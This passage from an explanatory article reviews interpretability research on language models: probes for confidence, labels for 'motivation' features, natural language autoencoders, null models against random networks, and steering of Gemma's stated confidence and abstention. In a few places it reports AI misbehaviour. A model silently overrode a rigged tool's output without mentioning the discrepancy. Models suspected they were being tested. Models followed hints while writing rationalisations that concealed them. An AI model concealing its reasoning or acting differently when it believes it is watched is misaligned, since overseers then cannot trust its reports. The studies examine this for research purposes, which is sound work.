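| Model | Always giving the more common result | Asking the model after it answers | Classifier on activations |
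|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 69.9% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.1% | 59.9% | 67.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 62.1% | 63.4% | 70.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 73.5% | 76.2% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.7% | 72.7% | 78.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 56.5% | 65.2% | 74.9% |

Predictions from the activations were between 5 and 22 percentage points more accurate than the constant guess. Gemma has the highest accuracy in the last column, mostly because it answered most questions correctly. Its AUROC was 0.62, the lowest of the six.

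Liu and colleagues write that asking the models for their confidence barely beats the constant guess. That is fair for the two Llama 2 models, but Llama 3 8B's stated confidence predicted correctness better than the classifier on its activations (AUROC 0.78 against 0.65). The case for activations is stronger on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, where they improved on the constant guess by 8 to 15 points, compared with about one point at most for asking.

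The classifier's figures are for the best layer in each model. Choosing the best of several dozen layers inflates the result unless researchers choose the layer on separate data.

In another version, the researchers converted each layer's activations to token probabilities, as if that layer were the last, and gave statistics about these probabilities, such as their spread, to the classifier. Classifiers that used only the earlier layers did better than those that used only the final layer. This suggests that activations contain information about correctness that is missing from the output probabilities, which is a good reason to look inside the model.

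### Accuracy and stated confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (March 2026), Miao and Ungar reported that a model's stated confidence is largely separate from the information in its activations about whether it will be right, though we might expect the first to draw on the second. They tested three families of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on questions about mathematics, general knowledge, trivia and common misconceptions.

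The researchers used three prompts. One told the model to solve a problem and didn't mention confidence. Another told it to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident it was that it could solve the problem, without solving it. The third asked for both. To measure accuracy, they had the model attempt each problem 50 times, so a problem it solved 35 times had an accuracy of 0.7. They recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything.

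They then trained one linear probe to predict accuracy from the activations under the solving prompt, and another to predict stated confidence from those under the rating prompt. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variance on test questions and the stated-confidence probe up to 85%. To compare the two probes' directions, the researchers calculated the cosine of the angle between their weights:

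cosine = w₁·w₂ / (length of w₁ × length of w₂)

A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are at right angles (orthogonal), and −1 means they are opposite. The cosine was below 0.04 in every layer.

This number alone is weak evidence. This model's residual stream has about 3,600 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that size typically have a cosine about 1/√3600, or 0.017, above or below zero. Probes with different weights can also make nearly the same predictions, so even two probes for the same property might have a low cosine.

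Miao and Ungar recognise this problem and compare larger sets of directions, ten that predict accuracy and ten that predict stated confidence. The average angle between the two sets was 76 to 80 degrees, depending on the layer, compared with about 79 degrees for random sets. After all ten accuracy directions were removed, the stated-confidence probe kept 96 to 99% of its explained variance. Removing the stated-confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72 to 96%. This is much better evidence that the two kinds of information are separate. However, the accuracy directions were weaker in this analysis, with only about 17 to 28% of the variance in accuracy attributable to them alone.

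Orthogonal directions can still carry related information. If three questions produce the activations (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), the first and second numbers lie along orthogonal directions, but each predicts the other perfectly. In the experiment, the most closely matched combinations of the two sets of directions had a correlation of up to 0.40. So the result does not imply that stated confidence is unrelated to accuracy.

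The angle between the confidence and accuracy directions also depended on the prompt and on how the researchers defined a direction. They calculated a second pair of directions as differences between average activations, such as the average for high-confidence questions minus the average for low-confidence ones. The cosine between these two directions reached 0.26 with the rating prompt but fell as low as −0.63 with the prompt that asked for both a rating and a solution. Miao and Ungar call this reversal "reasoning contamination". But the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning, so something in the prompt must have caused the reversal, such as the added instruction to solve the problem.

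They conclude that models have the information needed to state their confidence accurately but fail to use it. Whether models have this information depends on what the accuracy probe detects. The probe reads activations at the end of the prompt, before there is an answer, so it can only predict how often the model gets that question right. It could do so by recognising from the wording that a question is hard for every model, in which case it would be measuring difficulty rather than confidence.

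One way to test whether a probe is measuring question difficulty would be to train a second probe to predict the same accuracy labels from a different model's activations on the same questions. If the second probe did equally well, the first would probably be measuring difficulty. The folded X in the previous section is stronger evidence in this respect because it compares right and wrong answers to equally difficult questions.

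### Features labelled "motivation"

Researchers need labelled data to train a probe, but they label a sparse autoencoder's features only after training it. Usually, another language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a short description of the feature. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, would cost about $1,300 this way, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Nobody is likely to check most labels by hand at that scale.

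The label is therefore evidence about the texts in which a feature is active. Researchers can also calculate the feature's direct effect on the output by multiplying the vector it adds to the residual stream by the unembedding matrix. This shows which tokens' logits the feature raises or lowers, but misses any effect that passes through later layers.

Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features, has several with labels about motivation. One is labelled "terms related to motivation and motivational concepts". The tokens it promotes include "ivation" and "ivated", but also "ley", "oring", "own" and "ifs". Each of these tokens completes a word that begins with "mot": motivation, motivated, motley, motoring, Motown and motifs. The feature probably responds to the fragment "mot", and the label describes only the fragment's most common continuation.

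Another of Neuronpedia's features, from GPT-2, has a label about "motives or reasons behind actions" and promotes "motive", "motives" and "motivation". But it reads the residual stream before the first layer has run, when the vector for each token depends only on the token and its position. The rest of the text can't affect the feature, so it would respond much the same way to "a strong motive" and "no motive".

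In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, a feature in the first layer is labeled "motivation". According to Neuronpedia, its strongest direct effect is to lower the logits of "motivation", "motivate" and similar words. It also slightly raises those of "to" and "for", which often come after "motivation". This pattern makes sense if the feature is active when the word has just appeared and helps predict the next one, but makes little sense if the feature stores the model's own drive.

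A feature from layer 6 of the same model is a better candidate. Neuronpedia labels it "terms related to motivation and its drivers", and it promotes "prompted" as well as "motivated", so it seems to respond to meaning as well as spelling. But an article about motivating employees would probably activate it whether the model summarised the article carefully or poorly, so it may only detect the topic.

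### Describing activations in sentences

Natural language autoencoders produce a written description of an activation vector instead of a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model they want to study. The first, the verbaliser, writes a description of a vector h. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and has to produce a vector ĥ as close to h as possible. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, explains that the second copy is needed because nobody knows which thoughts an activation encodes, so researchers can't check a description directly.

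The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared distance from h to ĥ) / (average squared distance from h to the mean activation)

An FVE of 0.7 means the error is 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor always produced the average vector. The autoencoders in the study reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

These descriptions can help researchers form hypotheses. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out 491 and relied on that, and a separate method of tracing its computation supported this explanation. Without the descriptions, the researchers might have taken much longer to think of it.

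But many of the details in these descriptions are false. Researchers can check a description's claims about the text the model was reading, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the text's general theme were right more often than claims about names or details. They advise looking for themes and for claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. They call the false claims confabulations, a term from psychology for invented explanations that a person believes.

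The follow-up study *How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that the FVE guarantees little about whether the verbaliser's claims are plausible. The verbaliser first learns from Claude's descriptions of ordinary texts. The researchers told Claude to make these descriptions false, then trained an autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B in the usual way. Its FVE was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one that started with honest descriptions. Only 0.7% of its claims about the text were plausible, compared with 7.6% for the other autoencoder, which is also low.

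One explanation the researchers offer is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last token correctly, which accounted for most of the reconstruction. They tested only one fairly old model with a small training set. Larger autoencoders do better, and about 64% of the thematic claims from the Opus 4.6 autoencoder were plausible. Even so, the experiment shows that a description can be good enough to reconstruct an activation and still be mostly untrue.

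A description that mentions motivation might also come from the input text. Barez and colleagues warn that models trained to describe activations may reconstruct the original model's input and then infer an explanation from it, as any reader of that text could.

Counting such descriptions wouldn't produce a meaningful percentage either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used theirs to detect whether a model suspected that it was being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if any of the 50 descriptions indicated this suspicion. They warn that a result of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time. Suppose that 1% of descriptions mentioned motivation for no good reason, independently of one another. With 50 tokens per response,

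1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

so about 39% of responses would count as motivated. With 10 tokens per response, the figure would be about 10%.

### "Motivated reasoning" and hints

Some probes have "motivation" in their name because of how researchers labelled the data. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for "motivated reasoning" in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint, such as a sentence stating that an expert had chosen B. They labelled the reasoning "motivated" if the model switched from A to B, "aligned" if it answered B both times, and "resistant" if it answered A both times.

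The models often wrote an argument for B without mentioning the hint. The probes, which were nonlinear, predicted the "motivated" cases before the model started reasoning about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, did after reading the complete reasoning. Probes on the activations at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano.

This is good evidence that activations contain information about whether a hint will change the answer. In people, motivated reasoning means arguing towards a conclusion one wants to be true. Mirtaheri and Belkin did not measure anything like wanting, and their labels depend only on two answers and a hint. A model may also be more likely to follow a hint when it is unsure of the answer, so the early probes might partly be detecting low confidence. The probes provide no evidence about what makes a model start a task or persist with it.

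### Reverse inference

Suppose researchers avoid all these problems. They define motivated cases by behaviour, such as continuing after several failures, and find a feature that is active in 80% of motivated cases and 40% of others. The probability that the model is motivated when the feature is active still depends on how common motivated cases are.

If M stands for a motivated case and F for an active feature, Bayes' rule gives

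P(M | F) = P(F | M) × P(M) / [P(F | M) × P(M) + P(F | not M) × P(not M)]

where P(M | F) is the probability of M given F. If 20% of cases are motivated, this is

0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.48 = 1/3

At these rates, 200 of 1,000 cases are motivated, and the feature is active in 160 of them. It is also active in 320 of the other 800. So it is active in 480 cases, and only 160 of those are motivated.

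The feature still provides some information, since the probability of motivation rises from 20% to 33% when it is active and falls to about 8% when it is inactive. But anyone who took each activation to mean that the model was motivated would be wrong two times out of three. For that inference to be right 90% of the time, with 20% of cases still motivated and the feature active just as often in them, the feature would have to be active in only about 2% of the other cases. If half of all cases were motivated, the inference from the original feature would be right two times out of three.

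Neuroscientists use the term "reverse inference" for inferring a mental state from brain activity. Russell Poldrack drew attention to the problem with this inference in brain imaging in 2006. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of current methods for explaining AI systems, attributes the problem to the fact that a single neural system usually isn't tied to a single mental function. Similarly, if a feature is active when a language model persists, when it repeats itself and when it writes a long list, the feature's activity alone doesn't show which of these the model is doing.

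### The dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and reportedly asked it to judge their emotions. Using standard analyses of the time, they found small regions of the fish's brain whose signal appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs.

Like many others at the time, the researchers had left out a correction for multiple comparisons. A scan contains a very large number of small regions, and the analysis tests each one. With the usual threshold, a test on pure noise has a 5% chance of a positive result, so 1,000 tests will produce about 50 false positives. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 1,000 tests, this lowers the threshold from 5% to 0.005% and keeps the chance of even one false positive to no more than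 5%.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with a language model. The researchers took BERT, which Google released in 2018, and replaced its trained weights with random ones. They put 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over the tokens. They then tested whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with the review's sentiment. Several correlations were significant at the 5% level. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance.

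The paper calls this the easy case because a correction for multiple comparisons would remove it. That seems right for the individual correlations, which are weak, but less convincing for the probe. A random network still converts different words into different activations, so a probe can learn to tell "wonderful" from "terrible". A stricter threshold won't remove this result, because the probe detects a real difference in the input. The mistake would be to conclude that the network computes sentiment.

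The paper distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail. The examples in the table apply them to a search for a motivation signal.

| Failure | Example | What a multiple-comparison correction does |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | One of 400,000 neurons happens to correlate with persistence | Removes most chance findings of this kind, but not differences between datasets or training runs |
| Misspecification | Researchers fit one direction, but persistence depends on a complicated combination of many | Nothing |
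| Non-identifiability | Two incompatible explanations fit the data equally well | Nothing |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | A feature detects the word "motivation", and someone reports that the model is motivated | Nothing |

Even for chance findings, a multiple-comparisons correction works only if it counts every test. A researcher who tries 30 layers, 5 token positions and 4 ways of defining persistence has run 600 tests before looking at any individual neurons.

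The paper regards non-identifiability as the deepest of the four problems and illustrates it with a tiny network in which two components, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. One explanation is that A alone produces the output, and another is that B alone does. Both predict the output perfectly and are equally simple, so no amount of data from the unaltered network can distinguish them. Both are also incomplete. Forcing A to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which contradicts the explanation that B alone produces it. Forcing B to 1 likewise contradicts the explanation that A alone does.

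For the mismatch between measurement and claim, the paper recommends a null model: a comparison system known to lack the mechanism in question. Researchers run the same analysis on the trained network and on B random versions of it, then calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01. The paper's appendix applies this test to three kinds of probe.

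For sentiment in film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. At the usual 5% threshold, this means at least 5 of the 100 random networks matched the trained one at each layer. The trained network's advantage grew in the later layers, however. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. The paper rightly adds that the other layers still contain this information, since much of it is already in the vectors for individual words.

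The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations for their names in Pythia 160M, a small research model. Here, the researchers randomised the layers but kept the trained word vectors. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and this fell to about 38% after all the random layers. The trained layers raised it slightly, and their final result was clearly better than that of the random layers. So the trained layers do add geographical information, but someone comparing the probe only with guessing would have attributed to them much that was already in the word vectors.

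Sparse autoencoders need a similar comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 experiment in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights. A plausible label is therefore not enough to show that training produced a feature.

The test would also help with the accuracy results. Researchers could train a probe to predict which questions the trained model got right from the activations of a random network reading the same questions. If this probe did nearly as well as one on the trained model, most of the apparent confidence signal would be information about the wording of the questions. Liu and colleagues compare their classifier with a constant guess and with the model's stated confidence, but neither comparison rules this out.

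A claim about a feature can be wrong even if the results show a large advantage over random networks. Gemma's layer-6 "motivation" feature would probably pass this comparison, because a random network hasn't learned that "prompted" and "motivated" are related, but the feature could still be detecting a topic.

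## Changing activations to test for an internal confidence signal

Researchers test whether a model uses the information that a probe detects by changing the activations and seeing how the output changes, much as in the drug experiment on rats. Two studies led by Dharshan Kumaran at Google DeepMind did this for confidence in Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 62 layers. These studies provide the strongest internal evidence for any part of the composite claim.

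### Four ways to intervene

Steering tests sufficiency. If adding a "high confidence" vector raises the confidence a model states, changing the activations in that direction is sufficient to change the output. But, as in the smallpox example, the effect of strong steering may not show what the model does without it.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Usually, researchers first damage the input so that the model loses the behaviour they are studying, then restore the original activations at one place. If the behaviour returns, those activations were enough to produce it, even with the rest of the run damaged.

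Ablation tests necessity. Researchers replace the activations at one place with an average, and if the behaviour gets worse, the model needed the information there. If the behaviour doesn't change, the model may have had another copy of that information. In the tiny network from the previous section, either of two components can produce the output, so each is sufficient but neither is necessary.

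Researchers can test specificity with swapping, a form of patching in which they take activations from a run on one question and put them into a run on another. Any swap might disrupt the model. But if activations from a low-confidence question lower the model's confidence and those from an equally unrelated high-confidence question don't, disruption can't explain the difference.

All these methods also need a control location. If the same change works equally well one token later, the researchers haven't located the signal.

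### When a model forms its stated confidence

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model works out its confidence in an answer only when asked for a rating, or assesses the answer earlier and stores the result.

Gemma first answered trivia questions. A new prompt then presented each question with Gemma's answer, followed by a newline and instructions to choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with "Confidence:", and the model's next token began its rating. The ratings separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71.

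Attention only uses earlier positions, so the activations at the newline can depend on the question and the answer, but not on the instructions that follow. If changing these activations changes the rating in a way that is specific to confidence, Gemma must have assessed the answer before the request for a rating. The researchers compared the newline with the final colon, where the model produces its rating. They also used two control positions, the token right after the newline and an earlier colon in the instructions.

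**Steering.** The researchers averaged the activations for 25 questions that Gemma rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 that it rated "No chance". Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the vector doesn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. They scaled it to 3% of the residual stream's length, multiplied it by 2 or 5, and tested it on 200 other questions. At the newline, adding the vector raised the stated confidence and subtracting it lowered it, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the effect peaked in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the control positions was ineffective.

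These pushes, 6% or 15% of the stream's length, are small compared with the pushes of up to 125% in the smallpox example. The cosine between activations from two different questions is usually between 0.998 and 1. Between the steered and original activations, it was 0.999 at strength 2 and between 0.992 and 0.994 at strength 5. Only the weaker setting is within the natural range, although the paper describes both that way. But unusual activations alone can't explain the result, because the same push made activations about as unusual at the token after the newline, where it had no effect on confidence.

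**Patching.** The researchers replaced the initial vectors of all the answer's tokens with averages, so that Gemma no longer had access to what it had answered. On 200 questions where it had been highly confident, its rating fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original activations at one position in one layer and calculated

recovery = (patched confidence − damaged confidence) / (original confidence − damaged confidence)

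If confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.05 and patching brought it back to 0.27, the recovery would be about 24%. The actual recovery at the newline in layer 25 was 24.3%, compared with −1.4% at the next token. Recovery at the final colon was almost complete in the late layers, but this is less informative because the model computes its output directly from the activations there.

So the newline's activations are enough to restore some of the confidence, but far from all of it. Kumaran and colleagues point out that the damage still affected every other position, and that a model may have several overlapping ways to produce a rating.

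**Ablation.** Replacing the newline's activations with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence questions partly disrupted the ratings, again most strongly in layer 25. The same replacement at the next token had no effect. The researchers say that this average does not encode medium confidence, just as averaging the vectors for "brilliant" and "terrible" does not produce "mediocre". This claim is questionable because, if confidence varies along a line, as steering assumes, the average lies near the middle. Even if the average does encode medium confidence, the ablation still tests whether the newline's original activations are necessary, because the average contains nothing specific to the question.

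The newline's activations might encode the answer itself rather than confidence in it, so the researchers swapped them between questions of similar length. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered Gemma's confidence on a high-confidence question, and the opposite swap raised its confidence on a low-confidence one. Both changes were larger than those from swaps between two high-confidence or two low-confidence questions, which replace the content just as thoroughly. The effect was largest in layer 26 and did not appear at the next token.

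Low-confidence questions are probably also harder, so a signal for difficulty could have produced the same result. But a signal that reflected only difficulty should have been nearly as strong just before the answer, when Gemma had already processed the whole question, as it was at the newline. A linear probe explained only about 20% of the variance in stated confidence from activations just before the answer, compared with about 75% from activations at the newline.

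### The route from the answer to the rating

To trace how the information travels, the researchers set selected attention shares to zero, so that one position could no longer receive anything directly from another. With the full instructions, blocking the final colon's access to the newline made no difference. The more than one hundred tokens between them may pass the information along. The researchers therefore used a much shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. They blocked attention in 12 consecutive layers at a time and counted how often the rating changed.

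| Blocked connection | Ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to newline | About 20% | 22–28 |
| Newline to final colon | About 21% | 30–36 |
| Question and answer to final colon | About 10% | No more than the control |
| Token after newline to final colon (control) | About 10% | – |

The layers are in the right order for information to move from the answer to the newline and then to the colon. Gemma also does not seem to produce its rating by going back to the question and answer at the last moment.

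But the newline is only one route from the answer to the rating. With the full instructions, preventing every later token from using the answer changed 70% of ratings. Restoring only the newline's access to the answer reduced this to 40%, so the newline passes on much, though not all, of the answer's effect. The researchers call this the dominant mechanism rather than the only one, but even "dominant" seems a little strong, because preventing every later token from using the newline changed just 20% of ratings.

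### Replications and the question of timing

The team repeated the main tests with a scale from 0 to 100, with two other sets of questions, and with two other models. The newline generally stood out from the next token, but some results were weaker. Steering had less effect in Qwen 2.5 7B. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, swapping produced a trend that was not statistically significant. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, patching and swapping worked at the newline but ablation did not. The end of the model's written reasoning contained much the same information, so the model probably had a spare copy, which would make an ablation test fail.

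Kumaran and colleagues conclude that models form their confidence automatically while answering. In the experiments, however, Gemma was rereading its answer, in a prompt that began by telling it that it had given this answer before. The researchers argue that the activations at the newline would be the same whether Gemma was writing the answer or rereading it. That requires all the preceding text to be the same, but the prompt that originally produced the answers began differently, with the confidence instructions. The experiments are good evidence that Gemma assesses an answer before anyone asks for a rating, but weaker evidence that it does so while writing the answer.

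### What the figures of 38.0% and 10.0% measure

The study also tests whether stated confidence is just a summary of how probable the answer's tokens were. It reports that token probabilities explained 10.0% of the variance in stated confidence, while activations at the newline in layer 40 explained 38.0%. These two figures are different kinds of measurement.

The 10.0% comes from a regression that predicts stated confidence from six numbers. These are the average, lowest, highest and variance of the tokens' log-probabilities, and the values for the first and last tokens. The 38.0% is the improvement from adding the newline's activations to that regression:

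38.0% = variance explained by activations and probabilities together − variance explained by probabilities alone

Together, the two explain about 48%. The result also depends on the regression setup. The probe that explained about 75% of the variance at the newline used a different penalty on large weights, which may account for much of the gap between 75% and 38.0%. The 38.0% therefore doesn't measure how much of Gemma's confidence is at the newline.

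The comparison shows that stated confidence is not a simple function of those six numbers, since the researchers tested the regressions on questions they had not used for fitting. A more complicated function of the token probabilities might do better than 10.0%.

Better evidence comes from the last token before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities for the answer's first token. Steering, patching and ablation there had no effect on stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues relate this to a distinction in neuroscience between first-order accounts, in which confidence is a readout of the same signal that drives the choice, and second-order accounts, in which it comes from a partly separate evaluation that allows a person or animal to recognise a mistake after making it. A model could have both kinds of signal. Gemma's stated confidence fits a second-order account better, but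 the folded X shows that the logit difference in some models behaves much as a first-order account predicts.

A separate evaluation does not necessarily predict correctness better. In this experiment, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens separated right from wrong answers slightly better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71.

### Steering the decision to abstain

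*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tests whether confidence affects what a model does as well as what it says. The study has four phases, all with four-option factual questions:

1. Models answer 1,000 questions without being able to abstain. Their answer probabilities, after a temperature adjustment, provide a confidence figure for each answer.
2. They see the same questions with abstention as a fifth option.
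3. The researchers steer Gemma 3 27B on 500 of the questions while abstention is available.
4. The researchers tell models to abstain when their confidence is below a threshold, and vary the threshold from 0 to 100%.

In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of questions. Its accuracy was 69.1% on those it answered, compared with 63.7% on all questions in the first phase. Its confidence in the first phase predicted which questions it would abstain on. The effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its subject matter or how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%, and Gemma when its confidence was about 38%.

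Raising the threshold in the fourth phase made models abstain more, though they didn't follow the instruction exactly. GPT-4o abstained half the time when its confidence was 80% and the threshold was only 46%. Gemma hardly responded to the original wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best. Its result in this phase therefore depends on a prompt they selected for producing abstentions.

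For steering, the researchers ranked questions that Gemma had answered correctly by

margin = confidence in the best answer − confidence in abstaining

They selected 25 questions with high margins and 25 with low margins, subtracted the average activations for the low-margin questions from those for the high-margin ones, and scaled the result to 3% of the residual stream's length. They added this vector to the residual stream at the last token before the answer, as Lindsey did with the vector for "bread", at strengths α from −2 to 2, so the added vector was at most 6% of the stream's length. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, it abstained on 66.5% at α = −2 and on 7.0% at α = 2. Accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%. They describe no comparison with random vectors of the same length, but a random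 vector would be unlikely to change abstention so steadily, in opposite directions for positive and negative α.

### The 67.1% mediated share

If steering makes Gemma abstain more often, it may have lowered the model's confidence in its answers, or it may have raised the level of confidence the model needs before it answers. The researchers estimated how much of the effect came from each.

They measured the change in confidence as

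net confidence shift = change in confidence in the best answer − change in confidence in abstaining

Each unit of steering strength increased this shift by about 0.11. Each unit of the shift, in turn, changed the log-odds of abstaining (the logarithm of the odds) by −5.15. Allowing for rounding, the effect of steering through confidence was therefore

0.11 × (−5.15) ≈ −0.55

The total effect of one unit of steering was −0.82, which reduces the odds of abstaining to about 44% of what they were. Dividing one effect by the other gives the mediated share:

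−0.55 / −0.82 ≈ 67.1%

This figure comes with everything a reader needs to interpret it:

| What to specify | For the 67.1% |
|---|---|
| Numerator | The effect of steering on the log-odds of abstaining through the net confidence shift (−0.55) |
| Denominator | The total effect of steering on the log-odds of abstaining (−0.82) |
| Conditions | Gemma 3 27B, 500 four-option questions, layers 30 to 40, eight steering strengths |
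| Assumptions | Steering changes confidence before the decision, and no unmeasured factor distorts the link between them |
| Uncertainty | 95% intervals of −0.65 to −0.47 for the numerator and −0.89 to −0.67 for the denominator |

Dividing the ends of the numerator's interval by −0.82 gives a range of roughly 57% to 79%, before allowing for uncertainty in the denominator. The figure of 67.1% is therefore more precise than the data support. When the researchers accounted for question difficulty, the share was about 71%.

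The change in the decision rule accounted for 26.2%, and a remaining direct effect of −0.32 amounts to another 39%, so the three shares add up to about 132%. The researchers attribute this to the curved relationship between log-odds and probabilities. They consider the relative sizes meaningful, but because the shares don't sum to 100%, the first share of 67.1% doesn't imply that the other 32.9% came from something else.

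### Confidence or a tendency to abstain

A well-specified percentage can still measure something other than confidence. The net confidence shift includes the probability of abstaining. Because Gemma always chose the most probable option, it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than the best answer. Without steering, the best answer had an average probability of 0.37 and abstaining had 0.25. For a question with those values, any intervention that narrowed the gap by more than 0.12 would produce an abstention by definition. An intervention that made Gemma more likely to abstain without changing its confidence would therefore also appear to work through confidence.

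For example, suppose that the four answers have probabilities of 0.40, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, and abstaining has 0.30. If steering raises only the logit for abstaining, until its probability is 0.60, the best answer's probability falls to about 0.23. Measured confidence drops sharply, but the best answer is still four times as probable as each of the others, and its share of the probability given to the four answers is still 57%.

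That share could distinguish the two explanations, because it should change if steering alters Gemma's confidence in its answer and stay the same if steering only affects abstaining. The researchers rescaled probabilities this way to compare the first two phases and could do the same for the steered runs.

The steering vector has a similar problem, because it could partly encode a tendency to abstain. The activations came from a prompt that offered abstention, and Gemma's average confidence in abstaining was 0.12 for the high-margin questions and 0.27 for the low-margin ones. The researchers used that prompt because steering vectors are supposed to come from the context where they will be applied. A vector from the first phase, which had no abstention option, would provide a cleaner test.

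Another result suggests that abstention depends on more than confidence. Gemma's activations just before it answered in the first phase predicted whether it would later abstain. After the researchers removed the part of this signal that Gemma's stated confidence and answer probabilities could predict, the rest still predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.77, but they don't know what it represents.

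Other evidence also suggests that the vector encodes more than abstaining. The high-margin and low-margin questions differed more in confidence in the best answer (0.64 against 0.29) than in confidence in abstaining. If steering had only increased the tendency to abstain, Gemma should have abstained considerably more often at the same level of confidence in its best answer. In the analysis of the decision rule, that change accounted for only 26.2% of the effect. Most importantly, confidence from the phase without an abstention option predicted abstention in all four models tested. In Gemma, the odds of abstaining were 43% lower for each 0.1 increase in confidence.

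Confidence therefore likely contributes to the decision. But the steering experiment is better evidence for a direction that controls whether Gemma answers than for one that represents Gemma's chance of being right.

### Stated confidence and abstention in different places

Both studies steered Gemma 3 27B, so we can compare the positions where steering worked.

| Position | Effect on stated confidence | Effect on abstention |
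|---|---|---|
| Last token before the answer | None | Strong in layers 30–40 |
| Newline after the answer | Strong, peaking in layers 21–25 | Not tested |
| Token after the newline | None | Not tested |
| Colon before the rating | Strong, peaking in layers 30–35 | Not tested |

Changing Gemma's activations just before the answer affected its decision to answer but not its stated confidence. Changing a single confidence centre should affect both, so this result counts against Gemma having one. It also fits the behavioural evidence that stated confidence and answer probabilities are partly separate.

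The comparison is imperfect because the tasks and steering vectors differed. In the abstention study, Gemma produces its decision at the last token before the answer, so in that respect this token corresponds to the colon before the rating. The four options had also appeared by then, whereas an open question gives the model no answers to compare. This difference seems to matter, since activations before the answer explained up to 39% of the variance in stated confidence for four-option questions, compared with about 20% for open ones.

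A better test would use the same questions and steering vector throughout. Researchers could steer just before the answer, then measure abstention in some runs and stated confidence in others. If steering changed abstention but not stated confidence, that would be much stronger evidence for separate mechanisms.

### Neurons that rescale certainty

Some neurons, called entropy neurons, affect certainty at the very end of the network, whatever the question. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains that they act through a step the earlier equations left out, in which the model rescales its final residual stream to a standard size before computing the logits.

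Suppose the stream is (3, 4, 0) and the third number has no effect on the logits. The vector's length is 5, so dividing by the length gives (0.6, 0.8, 0). If an entropy neuron adds 12 to the third number, the length becomes 13 and the result is about (0.23, 0.31, 0.92). The first two numbers are now 5/13 as large as they were without the neuron's addition, and so is every logit. This has the same effect as a temperature of 2.6, which makes the probabilities less extreme but doesn't change the top answer. Real models divide by a slightly different measure of size, but the principle is the same.

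To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss, T. They then did the same while holding the rescaling factor at its original value, which gave a smaller change, D. The fraction of the effect that depends on rescaling is

1 − D/T

If T were 0.04 and D were 0.01, the fraction would be 75%. Like the 67.1%, this is a mediated share, but it is better in one respect because the researchers held the intermediate variable fixed instead of estimating its role from a regression. In GPT-2 Small, T and D differed substantially for six entropy neurons but not for 100 randomly chosen neurons. The researchers also found entropy neurons in several other models with up to 7 billion parameters.

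One of these neurons responds to repetition. When the researchers gave GPT-2 Small 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again, the model predicted each token in the repeat with very high confidence. They then capped the neuron's activation at its average over the first 100 tokens. The entropy of the output, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, fell by up to 70%. So the neuron normally lowers the model's confidence. This makes correct predictions slightly worse but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

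The researchers also found that induction heads partly drive the neuron. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help predict whatever followed it. Disabling three of them brought the neuron's activation close to its level before the repetition began.

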